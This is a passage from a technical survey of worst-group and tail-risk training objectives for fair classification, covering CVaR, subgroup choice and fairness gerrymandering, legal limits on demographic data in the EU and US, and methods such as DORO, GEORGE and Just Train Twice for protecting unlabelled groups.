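| Du and Wu's loss | 92.8 | 8 | 55.2 | 8 |
| LOS | 93.7 | 10 | 56.2 | 8 |
| CAR | 94.2 | 18 | 57.5 | 14 |
| CAR with mixed images | 94.9 | 22 | 60.1 | 18 |

Every method classified at least 84 per cent of the training images correctly in every ImageNet-LT class. An objective that targets the worst training loss therefore has little left to improve, and the large gap is between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones. The last row adds ConCutMix, which creates more training images by combining parts of existing ones. This gave a larger gain in overall accuracy than CAR alone and raised worst-class accuracy by another four points on both datasets.

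CAR penalises confusion between classes. It keeps a table whose entry in row i and column j estimates how often the network mistakes class j for class i, with zeros on the diagonal. Column j sums to the error rate of class j, so the largest column sum is the worst-class error. Zhu and colleagues multiply each column by a weight that is higher for rarer classes, and prove an upper bound on the resulting worst-class error. The bound includes the table's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the table can stretch a vector. They add this norm to the cross-entropy loss, using smooth estimates averaged over successive batches.

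The frequency weights probably contribute little. Each weight is 1/√(class share + r). With r = 0.2, which Zhu and colleagues recommend, the weights on CIFAR100-LT range only from 2.0 for the most common class to 2.2 for the rarest. Removing the weights lowered overall accuracy by about two points, but it also roughly halved the penalty, which could explain the drop.

iNaturalist is too thinly tested for a meaningful worst-class result. It has only three test images per species, so even a classifier with a true accuracy of 70 per cent on every species would be expected to miss all three images for about 220 of them. Du and Wu left it out for this reason, and Zhu and colleagues report only overall accuracy and averages by frequency band. On the few-shot species, CAR reached 73.7 per cent, compared with 72.1 for LOS.

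### Pretrained vision-language models

Starting from a large pretrained model can raise overall accuracy much further. On ImageNet-LT, Shinde and colleagues list 77.0 per cent for LIFT, which fine-tunes the vision-language model CLIP, and 50.1 per cent for their own loss on a network without this pretraining. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and it can classify an image without task-specific training by comparing the image with the name or description of each class.

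A classifier with high overall accuracy can still fail to recognise some classes. *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023) compared several ways of describing the classes to CLIP. In one set of tests, overall accuracy ranged from 60 to 68 per cent, but accuracy on the worst class was zero for every description method and both sizes of model. For the smaller model, combining several descriptions of each class instead of using the class name alone raised the average accuracy of the 50 worst classes from 10.6 to 18.7 per cent, but accuracy on the very worst classes barely changed.

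*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) found a similar problem when models return a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The researchers calibrated the sets to contain the true label for 90 per cent of images overall. On Stanford Cars, with its 196 types of car, CLIP's sets met this target but contained the true label for only 18 per cent of images in the worst class. Chance variation in a finite test would lower the worst-class figure only to about 56 per cent.

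More accurate models did better on the same cars. Worst-class coverage was 41 per cent for OpenCLIP and 52 per cent for SigLIP, and less than 1 per cent of classes had lower coverage than chance would explain. On sketches, however, worst-class coverage was zero for models trained on each of six image collections, even though the prediction sets contained the true label for 84 to 87 per cent of images overall. The failure was not confined to a few unusual classes, since between 10 and 15 per cent of them had lower coverage than chance would explain.

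## Choosing the subgroups

A classification task comes with its classes, but the developer must choose the groups. That choice changes the value of a tail-risk objective even if every prediction stays the same. Dividing the groups more finely can only raise the value when groups are weighted by their share of the data, but can also lower it when they are weighted equally. The number of possible groups grows much faster than the data, and the law often limits which attributes a developer may record.

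### Splitting a group under share weights

Suppose group A in the four-group example contains two subgroups. One makes up 50 per cent of the population and has a loss of 0.06, and the other makes up 10 per cent and has a loss of 0.30. A's average loss is still 0.10. But if the developer lists the subgroups separately, the second one replaces B in the tail, and CVaR at α = 0.25 rises from 0.256 to 0.32.

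Under share weights, splitting a group never lowers the score of a convex, law-invariant aggregator. The proof is an application of Jensen's inequality:

1. Cut the group into m pieces of equal size, each containing people from only one subgroup, and give every piece its subgroup's loss. The losses and their total weights are the same as after the split, so by law invariance the score is too.
2. Rotate the losses among the pieces, one place at a time, until every piece has had every loss once. This gives m lists with the same losses and weights, and therefore the same score.
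3. Average the m lists. Every piece now has the group's average loss, as it did before the split. By convexity, the score of this average is at most the average of the m scores, which is the score after the split.

If the subgroups cannot be divided exactly into equal pieces, the result follows by approximation. CVaR stays the same if all the subgroups remain in the tail or all remain outside it.

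Merging groups has the opposite effect. If the developer counts D as part of A, the merged group has a loss of 0.123, and CVaR falls from 0.256 to 0.204 and the maximum from 0.40 to 0.30. A developer who wants a good score therefore has a reason to keep the groups coarse.

At the other extreme, every person is a separate group. With the zero-one loss and an error rate of 0.145, CVaR at α = 0.25 is 0.145/0.25 = 0.58, because the worst-off quarter of people includes everyone the classifier gets wrong. As long as the error rate is below α, CVaR is the error rate divided by α, so minimising CVaR is the same as minimising the overall error rate. The finest division gives the highest CVaR but protects no particular group. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) similarly argue in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that nobody can demand fairness for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect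 classifier could be called unfair to the people it misclassifies.

### Copies of a group under equal weights

Splitting A into two groups lowered the equal-weighted CVaR earlier, and dividing A further lowers it more. Suppose the developer divides A into five groups, each with a loss of 0.10. With eight groups in total, the tail at α = 0.25 contains the worst two groups instead of only the worst one, so CVaR falls from 0.40 to 0.35. Dividing A into 37 such groups lowers it to 0.154, close to the population mean of 0.145.

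Averaging over a fixed number of groups instead of a fixed share prevents this trick, but the average can then be inflated by duplicating the worst group. The average loss of the two worst groups is 0.35 however many times A is copied, while listing D twice raises it to 0.40. Only the maximum stays the same whichever group is copied.

Weighting groups equally also makes a community's influence depend on how many categories it is divided into. If a form splits one community into three ethnic categories, that community can receive three times the weight of an equally large community with one category. An auditor can prevent deliberate manipulation by fixing the groups and their weights before seeing any results, but someone still has to choose them.

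### Fairness gerrymandering

A classifier can treat groups equally on each attribute and very unequally on combinations of attributes. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. In their example, a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier gives a positive label to every Black man and every white woman, but to no Black women or white men. Half of each race and half of each gender therefore receive a positive label.

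Suppose a classifier's error rate is 0.05 for Black men and white women and 0.35 for Black women and white men, and the four groups are the same size. Men, women, Black people and white people each have an error rate of 0.20. Every coherent risk measure over the two sexes, or over the two races, is also 0.20, so training with either set of groups would have no gap to correct. Over the four intersectional groups, CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.35.

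The problem also occurs with real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in experiments published in 2019, common fairness methods often satisfied their constraints on single attributes but substantially violated them for intersectional groups. The methods included reweighting the examples and adjusting a trained classifier's predictions.

Using every intersection as a group avoids gerrymandering, but the number of intersections grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With d yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^d groups if every attribute is specified and 3^d if some can be left open, as in "women over 60" of any race. Ten attributes give 1,024 full combinations and 59,049 groups. In a dataset of 20,000 people, a full combination would contain about 20 people on average, and many would contain far fewer. If four independent traits have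 shares of 50, 10, 10 and 5 per cent, about five of the 20,000 people would have all four.

### Searching for the worst group

Kearns and colleagues argue that the number of groups is not itself a serious statistical obstacle, because the data needed to estimate rates for all 2^d combinations grows only in proportion to d. However, their definition of fairness multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. A 50-point gap for 1 per cent of the population therefore counts the same as a one-point gap for half of it. Like share-weighted CVaR, this weighting gives very small groups little protection.

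The harder problem is computation, since an auditor cannot check millions of groups one by one. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group with a gap is equivalent to a standard learning problem, in which a simple rule must predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If some rule predicts them better than chance, the people it picks out form a group that the classifier treats differently. This problem is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple rules such as combinations of attribute values, but in practice ordinary learning methods such as regression often find good rules.

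They build a training method on this equivalence. One algorithm, the auditor, searches for the group with the largest violation. Another, the learner, chooses a classifier that balances accuracy against the violations found so far. Each responds to the average of the other's past choices, and the result is a random mixture of classifiers. On data about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes, the method approximately equalised false positive rates across every group that a linear rule could define, where a linear rule selects people whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds some threshold. The classifiers still had useful accuracy.

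A worst-group objective could use the same kind of search. Group DRO stores a weight for every group, which becomes impractical with millions of groups, whereas a search only has to find the group with the highest loss at each step. But the family of rules that defines the groups must be simple relative to the amount of data, or the search will pick out people who happen to have high losses in the sample.

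### Attributes and categories in practice

Developers can choose attributes based on the law, the likely harm or how a classifier is known to fail. A hospital might include the type of scanner, which no discrimination law covers but which can affect accuracy. Clustering can suggest further groups that nobody recorded. Kearns and colleagues cite Facebook's hate speech rules at the time as an example of a policy that protected any group defined by a combination of race, sex, religious affiliation, serious disability and other listed attributes.

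A coarse category can hide differences between its members. Dentcheva and Tian divide the people in the Adult census data into White, Black and Other. "Other" makes up only 5 per cent of the data and includes Asian and Native American respondents, among others. A classifier could do badly on one of these populations without raising the category's loss much. One practical approach is to audit with fine categories but train with coarser ones, because noisy losses from tiny groups can misdirect the weights during training.

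Overlapping groups need more care because the share-weight formulas assume that everyone belongs to exactly one group. If a developer lists men, women, Black people and white people as four groups, their shares add up to 200 per cent. Halving the shares brings the total back to 100 per cent, but the CVaR of these groups still misses the gerrymandered classifier. A developer can instead calculate a separate score for each attribute and take the average or the maximum. The result is still coherent and avoids tiny groups, but it can also miss gaps that appear only at the intersections. A compromise is to include the single attributes and the intersections that have enough examples or a known history of poor treatment.

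Williamson and Menon define group losses for continuous attributes such as age or income without dividing them into categories. But a dataset may contain only one person with a given income, and that person's loss is a poor estimate of the average loss at that income. Developers therefore usually divide the range into bands. The choice of boundaries can hide a high loss. If a classifier does badly on people aged 78 to 85, a boundary at 80 splits them between two bands, and each band averages their losses with those of people it classifies better. Overlapping bands or a smooth curve of loss against age would make the result less sensitive to the boundaries.

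Some people fit none of the listed categories or decline to answer. If the developer leaves them out of the group losses, training under the maximum or CVaR gives their errors no weight. A "not recorded" group keeps them in the objective, but its members may have little in common, and a low average loss for the group can hide high losses for some of them.

### Risk by class and group

Dentcheva and Tian combine losses in three stages, which lets them protect groups and classes at once. They first calculate a risk for each combination of true class and group, then combine the group risks within each class, and finally combine the results across classes. Each stage uses the mean plus upper semideviation, and because each stage is coherent, the overall risk measure is too.

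For two groups with shares π₁ and π₂ of a class, and risks r₁ and r₂, the second stage gives

π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ + κ × π₁π₂ × |r₁ − r₂|.

With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, risks of 0.2 and 0.5, and κ = 1, the mean is 0.26 and the penalty is 0.048. The penalty raises the smaller group's effective weight from 0.20 to 0.36. Comparing groups within each class also reveals differences that can cancel out in the average loss, as when one group has more missed positives and another has more false alarms.

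To train a linear classifier on this objective, Dentcheva and Tian approximate each stage from below with linear functions. In each round, the algorithm measures the risk of each cell, finds the worst-case weights for groups and classes, adds new linear functions, and solves the approximate problem again. It stops when the approximation matches the true objective.

They tested the method on 100 random samples of 20,000 people from Adult, training on 70 per cent of each sample. Their main measure was the ratio of the lowest to the highest true positive rate among the groups, which is 1 when the classifier identifies the same proportion of high earners in every group. With race as the attribute, the ratio averaged 0.743 for an ordinary support vector machine and 0.876 for the new method. The ratio for the closest competitor, which limits the covariance between the attribute and the classifier's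 scores, was about 0.018 lower than the new method's. With sex as the attribute, the ratios were 0.953 for the new method and 0.948 for the covariance method, a statistically indistinguishable difference.

The new method also had the highest F1 score, so the ratio is unlikely to have improved purely through levelling down. But Dentcheva and Tian do not report each group's true positive rate, so it is unclear how much the worst-off group gained. Their significance tests also treat the 100 samples as independent, although the samples come from the same 48,842 people and overlap heavily. This makes the differences look more certain than they are.

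### The same classifier under finer groups

A second experiment shows how strongly the choice of groups affects the measured gap. Dentcheva and Tian trained classifiers on data from 20,000 people from California to predict who has public health insurance, then tested them on 5,000 people from each of eight states. They divided people by sex, by race and by both. The table gives the ratio of the lowest to the highest true positive rate among the groups, averaged over the states. The reductions method trains a classifier under a constraint on differences between groups.

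| Groups | Number of groups | Support vector machine | Covariance method | Reductions method | Dentcheva and Tian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Race | 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Sex and race | 10 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The support vector machine does not use the groups in training, so the fall from 0.95 to 0.56 comes almost entirely from how the researchers divided the test data. Some of the fall is chance, since the gap between the highest and lowest of ten noisy rates is usually wider than the gap between two. With ten groups, a statistical test rejected equal rates for this classifier in 8 per cent of cases, not far above the 5 per cent expected if the rates were equal.

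Dentcheva and Tian conclude that their method's advantage grows with the number of groups, but on the insurance data the improvement seems to come from how the method treats classes. When they tested its settings there, strengthening the penalty for differences between classes cut the inequality between the race groups' true positive rates by more than half, while strengthening the penalty for differences between groups had almost no effect. Extra weight on the rarer class, people with public insurance, probably made the classifier predict that class more often. That raises the true positive rate in every group and can bring the ratio between groups' rates closer to 1 even if the differences don't shrink.

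This would also fit the results for Texas, Florida and Georgia. With ten groups, F1 fell from the support vector machine's 0.675 to 0.640 in Texas, from 0.679 to 0.656 in Florida, and from 0.691 to 0.662 in Georgia. Dentcheva and Tian point out that public insurance coverage is much higher in the other five states. Where fewer people have public insurance, more of the additional positive predictions are wrong. F1 rose in the other five states, by as much as 2.4 points in California, and the average over all eight was almost unchanged. A developer who looked only at this average would miss the declines in three states, so the states could reasonably have been used as groups.

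### Wrong and inferred attributes

Errors in recorded attributes mix the groups. Suppose a minority makes up 10 per cent of the population and has a loss of 0.40, while the majority has a loss of 0.10. If 20 per cent of the records are wrong at random, 18 per cent of the population are majority members recorded as minority, and only 8 per cent are correctly recorded minority members. The recorded minority is therefore 69 per cent majority. The measured loss is 0.19 for the recorded minority and 0.11 for the recorded majority, so the measured gap is 0.08 when the true gap is 0.30.

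This effect is general, by the splitting inequality. If the errors are unrelated to people's losses within their true groups, each recorded group's loss is an average of the true groups' losses. With share weights, a convex, law-invariant measure then cannot be higher for the recorded groups than for the true ones. Random errors can therefore make a classifier look fairer but not less fair, apart from chance variation in the sample. They also weaken training, because much of the extra weight intended for the minority goes to majority members.

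Dentcheva and Tian tested this by changing the recorded attribute for 20 per cent of the training examples in Adult while keeping the test data correct. When the attribute was race, their method's ratio fell only from 0.876 to 0.874. The table shows the results for sex.

| Method | Ratio with correct attributes | Ratio with 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Dentcheva and Tian | 0.953 | 0.946 |
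| Covariance method | 0.948 | 0.947 |
| Donini and colleagues' constraint | 0.927 | 0.905 |
| Reductions method | 0.939 | 0.903 |

Part of the new method's robustness may come from its penalty for differences between classes, which depends much less on the recorded attributes. When race was the attribute, strengthening this penalty reduced inequality more than strengthening the penalty for differences between groups. With two groups, the group penalty also adjusts the weights based only on which group has the higher risk, so an error that shrinks the measured gap without reversing it still shifts weight towards the right recorded group.

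Errors in inferred attributes are harder to deal with than random errors. Some organisations that do not know people's race estimate it from their surnames and addresses. These estimates are more likely to identify members of a minority who live in segregated neighbourhoods, and a classifier may do better or worse on them than on other members. The measured gap between groups can then be too large as well as too small. Checking the estimates against a smaller sample in which people report their own race would show how accurate the estimates are and whether their errors are related to the classifier's losses.

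### Legal limits on group data

EU law treats racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation as special categories of personal data, which organisations may process only in limited circumstances. Sex and age are not special categories. The AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved this permission from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

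The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* permits the processing only where it is strictly necessary, a limit that the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping in a joint opinion in January 2026, as the National Law Review reported. It also sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies strong security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
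- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

These conditions affect how a developer can use a tail-risk objective. Training on race labels could qualify as bias correction, but the developer would first have to show that methods without such labels do not work. A developer who analyses many intersections must justify the use of each sensitive attribute. The bar on sharing makes it difficult to give the labels to an outside auditor, and because of the deletion rule, the developer may have to collect them again to check a later version of the classifier. Article 4a does not require the newly covered organisations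 to look for bias.

In the United States, the rules depend on the sector. For credit, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally prohibits lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2017) describes exceptions for certain home loans, and its *Comment for 1002.5* explains that lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act generally have to collect applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. A mortgage lender may therefore have the data to calculate each group's loss, but a credit card company usually has to infer race or do without it.

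A lender that has data on applicants' race or sex may still be prohibited from training on it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) prohibits lenders from considering an applicant's race or sex, or the applicant's decision not to disclose them, "in any aspect of a credit transaction", unless the law permits or requires it. This clearly rules out a classifier that uses race to decide on an application. It is less clear whether the rule also prohibits a classifier that never receives an applicant's race but whose developer used race to weight the training losses.

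Meanwhile, US regulators have reduced the pressure on lenders to look for gaps. Under the theory of disparate impact, a policy can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if it never mentions race and nobody intended to discriminate. Regulation B had referred to this "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The analysis links the change in policy to an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. In April 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others,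 won't enforce disparate impact*.

The CFPB's rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that courts might not accept the agency's reading of the Act. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of community development organisations in Massachusetts challenged the rule in federal court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). If the rule stands, the CFPB will not treat a large gap in a lender's group losses, by itself, as a violation of the Act.

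## Protecting groups that are not labelled

A developer who cannot record race or sex can apply conditional value at risk (CVaR) to the losses of individual examples instead of groups. This limits the average loss of every sufficiently large group, including groups that nobody has thought of. But the limit is often too loose to be useful, and the examples with the highest losses may be mislabelled. Other methods try to infer the groups from a first model's features or errors, but most still need some group labels to choose between trained models.

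### A guarantee for every large group

CVaR over examples is the average loss of the worst-off share α of the examples. With n examples, it is the highest weighted average of their losses in which no example has a weight above 1/(αn). A group whose share p is at least α cannot have a higher average loss than this:

1. The group's average loss is the weighted average that gives each member a weight of 1/(pn) and everyone else zero.
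2. Since 1/(pn) is at most 1/(αn), CVaR permits this weighting, and CVaR is the highest value that any permitted weighting gives.

The proof doesn't depend on how the group is defined, so it covers every intersectional group with a share of at least α. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) states the guarantee with α set to the share of the smallest group. Protection is weaker for a group whose share p is below α. If losses are never negative, the group's average loss is at most α/p times the CVaR, so the limit doubles when p is half of α.

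The bound is loose for most groups because the tail mixes people from all of them. Suppose the losses in the four-group example are error rates, so the classifier is wrong for 14.5 per cent of people. Covering group D, which has a 5 per cent share, requires α = 0.05. The tail then contains only errors, so CVaR is 1, although D's error rate is 0.40. At α = 0.25, which covers A and B, the bound is 0.58, but their error rates are 0.10 and 0.14.

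Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, expect this kind of bound to be tight when all members of a group have the same loss. The worst case is a group with a low average loss that includes some members with very high losses. Training may then concentrate on that group, even though it is already doing well on average.

Grouping people by a continuous attribute can also produce CVaR over examples. Royset describes applying a risk measure to the average loss at each value of a sensitive characteristic. If the characteristic is exact income and no two people have the same income, every group has one member, so CVaR over groups is identical to CVaR over examples.

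As with CVaR over groups, training can raise losses outside the tail for no benefit unless the objective also includes the mean loss. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) points out that this can harm well-served groups.

### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues had another reason to protect unlabelled groups. People may stop using a speech recogniser that works badly for them. The next version is then trained on fewer examples from their group and may work even worse for them.

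In this model, a fixed number of new users join each group in every round, and the fraction of existing users who stay falls as the group's loss rises. Suppose 1,000 users join each group per round and the fraction who leave equals the group's error rate. A group with an error rate of 0.2 settles at 5,000 users, because 1,000 then leave each round, while a group with an error rate of 0.5 settles at 2,000.

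Even equal treatment can be unstable under average-loss training. Suppose the model must predict the same number for everyone, the true value is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and the loss is the squared error. If the groups are the same size, the best prediction is 0 and both have a loss of 1. If one group becomes slightly larger, the prediction moves towards it, so its loss falls and more of its users stay. When the fraction who stay is exp(−loss), a small imbalance grows by about 10 per cent per round.

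To prevent this, Hashimoto and colleagues minimise the worst average loss over all reweightings of the examples within a fixed chi-square divergence of the original weights, a measure based on squared differences. The objective is the smallest value, over all thresholds η, of

η + √(1 + (1/α − 1)²) × √(average of max(loss − η, 0)²).

As with CVaR, examples with losses below the threshold have no weight. Above the threshold, an example's weight grows with its loss, whereas CVaR weights all such examples equally. The objective bounds the loss of every group with a share of at least α, as long as α is at most 0.5. It is more conservative than necessary, because it permits a divergence of (1/α − 1)² when 1/α − 1 would be enough. For α = 0.2, these are 16 and 4.

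The first test of the method was a simulation with two groups. One linear classifier was accurate for both groups, but the best linear classifier for one group classified only half of the other group correctly. With average-loss training, the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. The robust method kept it at about 80 per cent.

A second experiment used autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. The researchers asked 1,000 online workers to each retype ten tweets in one of the two dialects, rate the system and say whether they would keep using it. They used the answers to simulate which users would leave over time. For the African-American English tweets, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the other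 tweets.

This is limited evidence that the method keeps a minority from leaving, because the departures were simulated and the workers did not have to belong to the group whose tweets they typed. The retention argument also doesn't apply to people who cannot leave, such as defendants whom a court assesses with a risk score. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, where the examples with the highest losses may not come from the groups that have suffered discrimination.

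### Why the objective can reduce to average error

With zero-one loss, CVaR over examples contains no more information about a classifier than its overall error rate does. As in the earlier case where every person was a separate group, it is the error rate divided by α, up to the point where the tail contains nothing but errors. Therefore

CVaR = the smaller of 1 and (error rate / α).

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that a family of robust objectives, including the one based on chi-square divergence, ranks classifiers by average error in the same way. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) give the formula for CVaR in *Boosted CVaR Classification*.

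Suppose a minority makes up 20 per cent of the population. One classifier is wrong for 10 per cent of each group, and another is wrong for half of the minority and nobody else. Both have an overall error rate of 10 per cent, so at α = 0.2 both have a CVaR of 0.5.

A smooth loss such as cross-entropy changes the objective, because it gives some errors higher losses than others. But Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, the robust objective still has a solution that minimises the overall error rate. With limited data and two classes, the robust objective behaves like average-loss training with a steeper loss, which gives more weight to badly classified examples. The threshold formula shows this for CVaR, because once ρ is fixed, training minimises the average of max(loss − ρ, 0), which depends on each example's loss but not on its group.

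The objective can still help if the model is too simple to serve every group well. In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, 90 per cent of values lie near −1 and 10 per cent near 1, and the model is a single number fitted to minimise the distance to them. Training on the average loss gives about −1, while their method gives a number close to 0, which is about equally far from both groups. This works because losses differ much more between the groups than within them.

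Requiring all members of a known group to have the same weight also removes the problem, because a group's error rate can take any value between 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with classes as the groups, and measured the error rate under the worst permitted change in class frequencies. On the Adult census data, it was 30.4 per cent both for average-loss training and for reweighting individual examples, but 19.1 per cent for reweighting whole classes. Reweighting individual examples raised the overall error rate on all eight datasets, so by their theorem it did no better than average-loss training on the worst-case error rate it was meant to reduce.

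Choosing at random between several classifiers is another way around the result. Suppose five classifiers are each wrong for 10 per cent of people, but no person is misclassified by more than one of them. At α = 0.1, each classifier alone has a CVaR of 1. If the system picks one of the five at random for each prediction, nobody's chance of an error exceeds 0.2, so CVaR falls to 0.2. Random choice spreads the errors over more people, but the overall error rate stays at 10 per cent. Zhai and colleagues train such a set of classifiers by boosting, in which each new classifier gives more weight to examples that earlier ones got wrong.

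### Mislabelled examples in the tail

Wrong labels can misdirect training that focuses on the examples with the highest loss, as they can for rare classes. Laguel and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that outliers have already been removed.

DORO showed how much outliers can matter, using 5,049 training records from the COMPAS data on reoffending. Training on CVaR or the chi-square objective gave lower and less stable accuracy than average-loss training. The paper then removed 1,000 records in five rounds, each time retraining an ordinary classifier and dropping the 200 records with the highest losses. On the remaining data, both robust methods became stable and accurate. When 20 per cent of the remaining labels were flipped, both got much worse again, while average-loss training barely changed. The label flipping is stronger evidence than the removal, because removing the hardest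 records may also have removed correctly labelled people whom the classifier served badly.

In each training batch, DORO discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses, then computes CVaR or the chi-square objective on the rest. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Average loss | CVaR over examples | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
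| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Discarding outliers helped on all three datasets, although the confidence intervals for the two CVaR methods overlap on CivilComments. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs was 21 points for CVaR and 17 for DORO, compared with 9 for average-loss training.

But DORO cannot distinguish a mislabelled example from a correctly labelled member of a small group. The smallest group in the CelebA experiment made up about 0.8 per cent of the data, so with ε = 0.01, a setting the researchers used, DORO could discard all of it. Their theoretical guarantee is also weak for such a group. It limits the worst-group loss to the larger of three times the DORO objective and

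(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where σ is an upper limit on the root mean square loss. With α = 0.008 and ε = 0.005, this is about 27σ, too high to be informative. The best results came from α = 0.25, far above the smallest group's share, so the guarantee for large groups doesn't explain the gain either.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence and that its filtering can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) still combines CVaR with trimming of the highest losses, in models that predict the time until an event.

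### Clustering within classes

Examples with the same label can differ in important ways that the label doesn't record. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a chest X-ray classifier that recognised collapsed lungs much less reliably in patients without a chest drain. Drains are the usual treatment, so the classifier did worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

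Their method, GEORGE, looks for such hidden subclasses in three steps:

1. Train a network on average loss.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the features that the network's final layer receives.
3. Train a new network with group DRO, which minimises the worst-group loss, using the clusters as groups.

A classifier's final layer must treat two subclasses alike if their features have the same distribution. A gap in accuracy between them therefore means their features differ, so clustering may be able to separate them.

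GEORGE raised worst-subclass accuracy from 63.3 to 76.2 per cent on Waterbirds and from 40.3 to 53.7 per cent on CelebA. Group DRO with the true subclass labels reached 89.3 per cent on CelebA. GEORGE's clusters on CelebA were very impure, and only about 14 per cent of the images in the cluster that best matched blond men showed blond men. Using features from BiT, a large pre-trained network, for the clustering raised that share to 93 per cent and worst-subclass accuracy to 87.3 per cent. But on the other datasets, features from the network trained on the task worked better.

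GEORGE did not clearly improve results on images of skin lesions, but its clusters revealed a group that the original labels did not distinguish. In 70 per cent of the runs, one cluster consisted mainly of benign lesions that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose, and the classifier did worse on these than its overall results suggested.

### Training twice on the errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a first model's mistakes instead of its features. They train a network on average loss, stop before it fits every example, and record which training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second network on data that include each of these examples many times.

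The errors contain a disproportionate number of examples from the groups that need help. On Waterbirds, images of waterbirds on land made up only 1.2 per cent of the training set but 19 per cent of the errors. When Liu and colleagues replaced each error with a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups mattered more than the particular examples.

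Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7 per cent on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6 for average-loss training, 75.9 for CVaR over examples and 91.4 for group DRO. Across four datasets, it closed an average of 75 per cent of the gap in worst-group accuracy between average-loss training and group DRO, but average accuracy fell by about four points.

Both Just Train Twice and CVaR emphasise examples with high losses, but CVaR reselects them at every step. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land in the CVaR tail varied between 1 and 10 per cent during training. When Just Train Twice updated its error list every 10 passes through the data instead of every 50, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.6 to 77.1 per cent.

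### Adversarial reweighting

In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) train a second model, called the adversary, to choose the weights. The adversary takes each example's features and label as input and is trained to maximise the weighted loss, while the classifier is trained to minimise it. The adversary is a simple linear model, so it can raise the weights of a whole region of the data but cannot easily raise the weights of only the scattered mislabelled examples.

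The table shows the lowest AUC among the demographic groups. AUC measures performance as the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. LSAC is a dataset on law school admissions.

| Dataset | Average loss | Hashimoto and colleagues | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

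The gains on Adult and LSAC were small, and on COMPAS the worst group did slightly worse than with average-loss training. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the features and labels in COMPAS contain too little information about group membership. A linear model predicted race from them with 61 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on Adult and 94 per cent on LSAC. These figures are hard to compare, though, because always guessing the largest group also gives high accuracy when most people belong to it. Labelling mistakes in COMPAS may be another cause, since flipping labels in Adult made adversarial reweighting less accurate.

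### Choosing a model without group labels

Several of these methods need no group labels in training but use them to choose settings, such as when to stop training. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of using group labels this way by tuning three methods twice on validation data, once for worst-group accuracy and once for average accuracy. One of the three, Learning from Failure, trains two networks together and biases one towards easy examples. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

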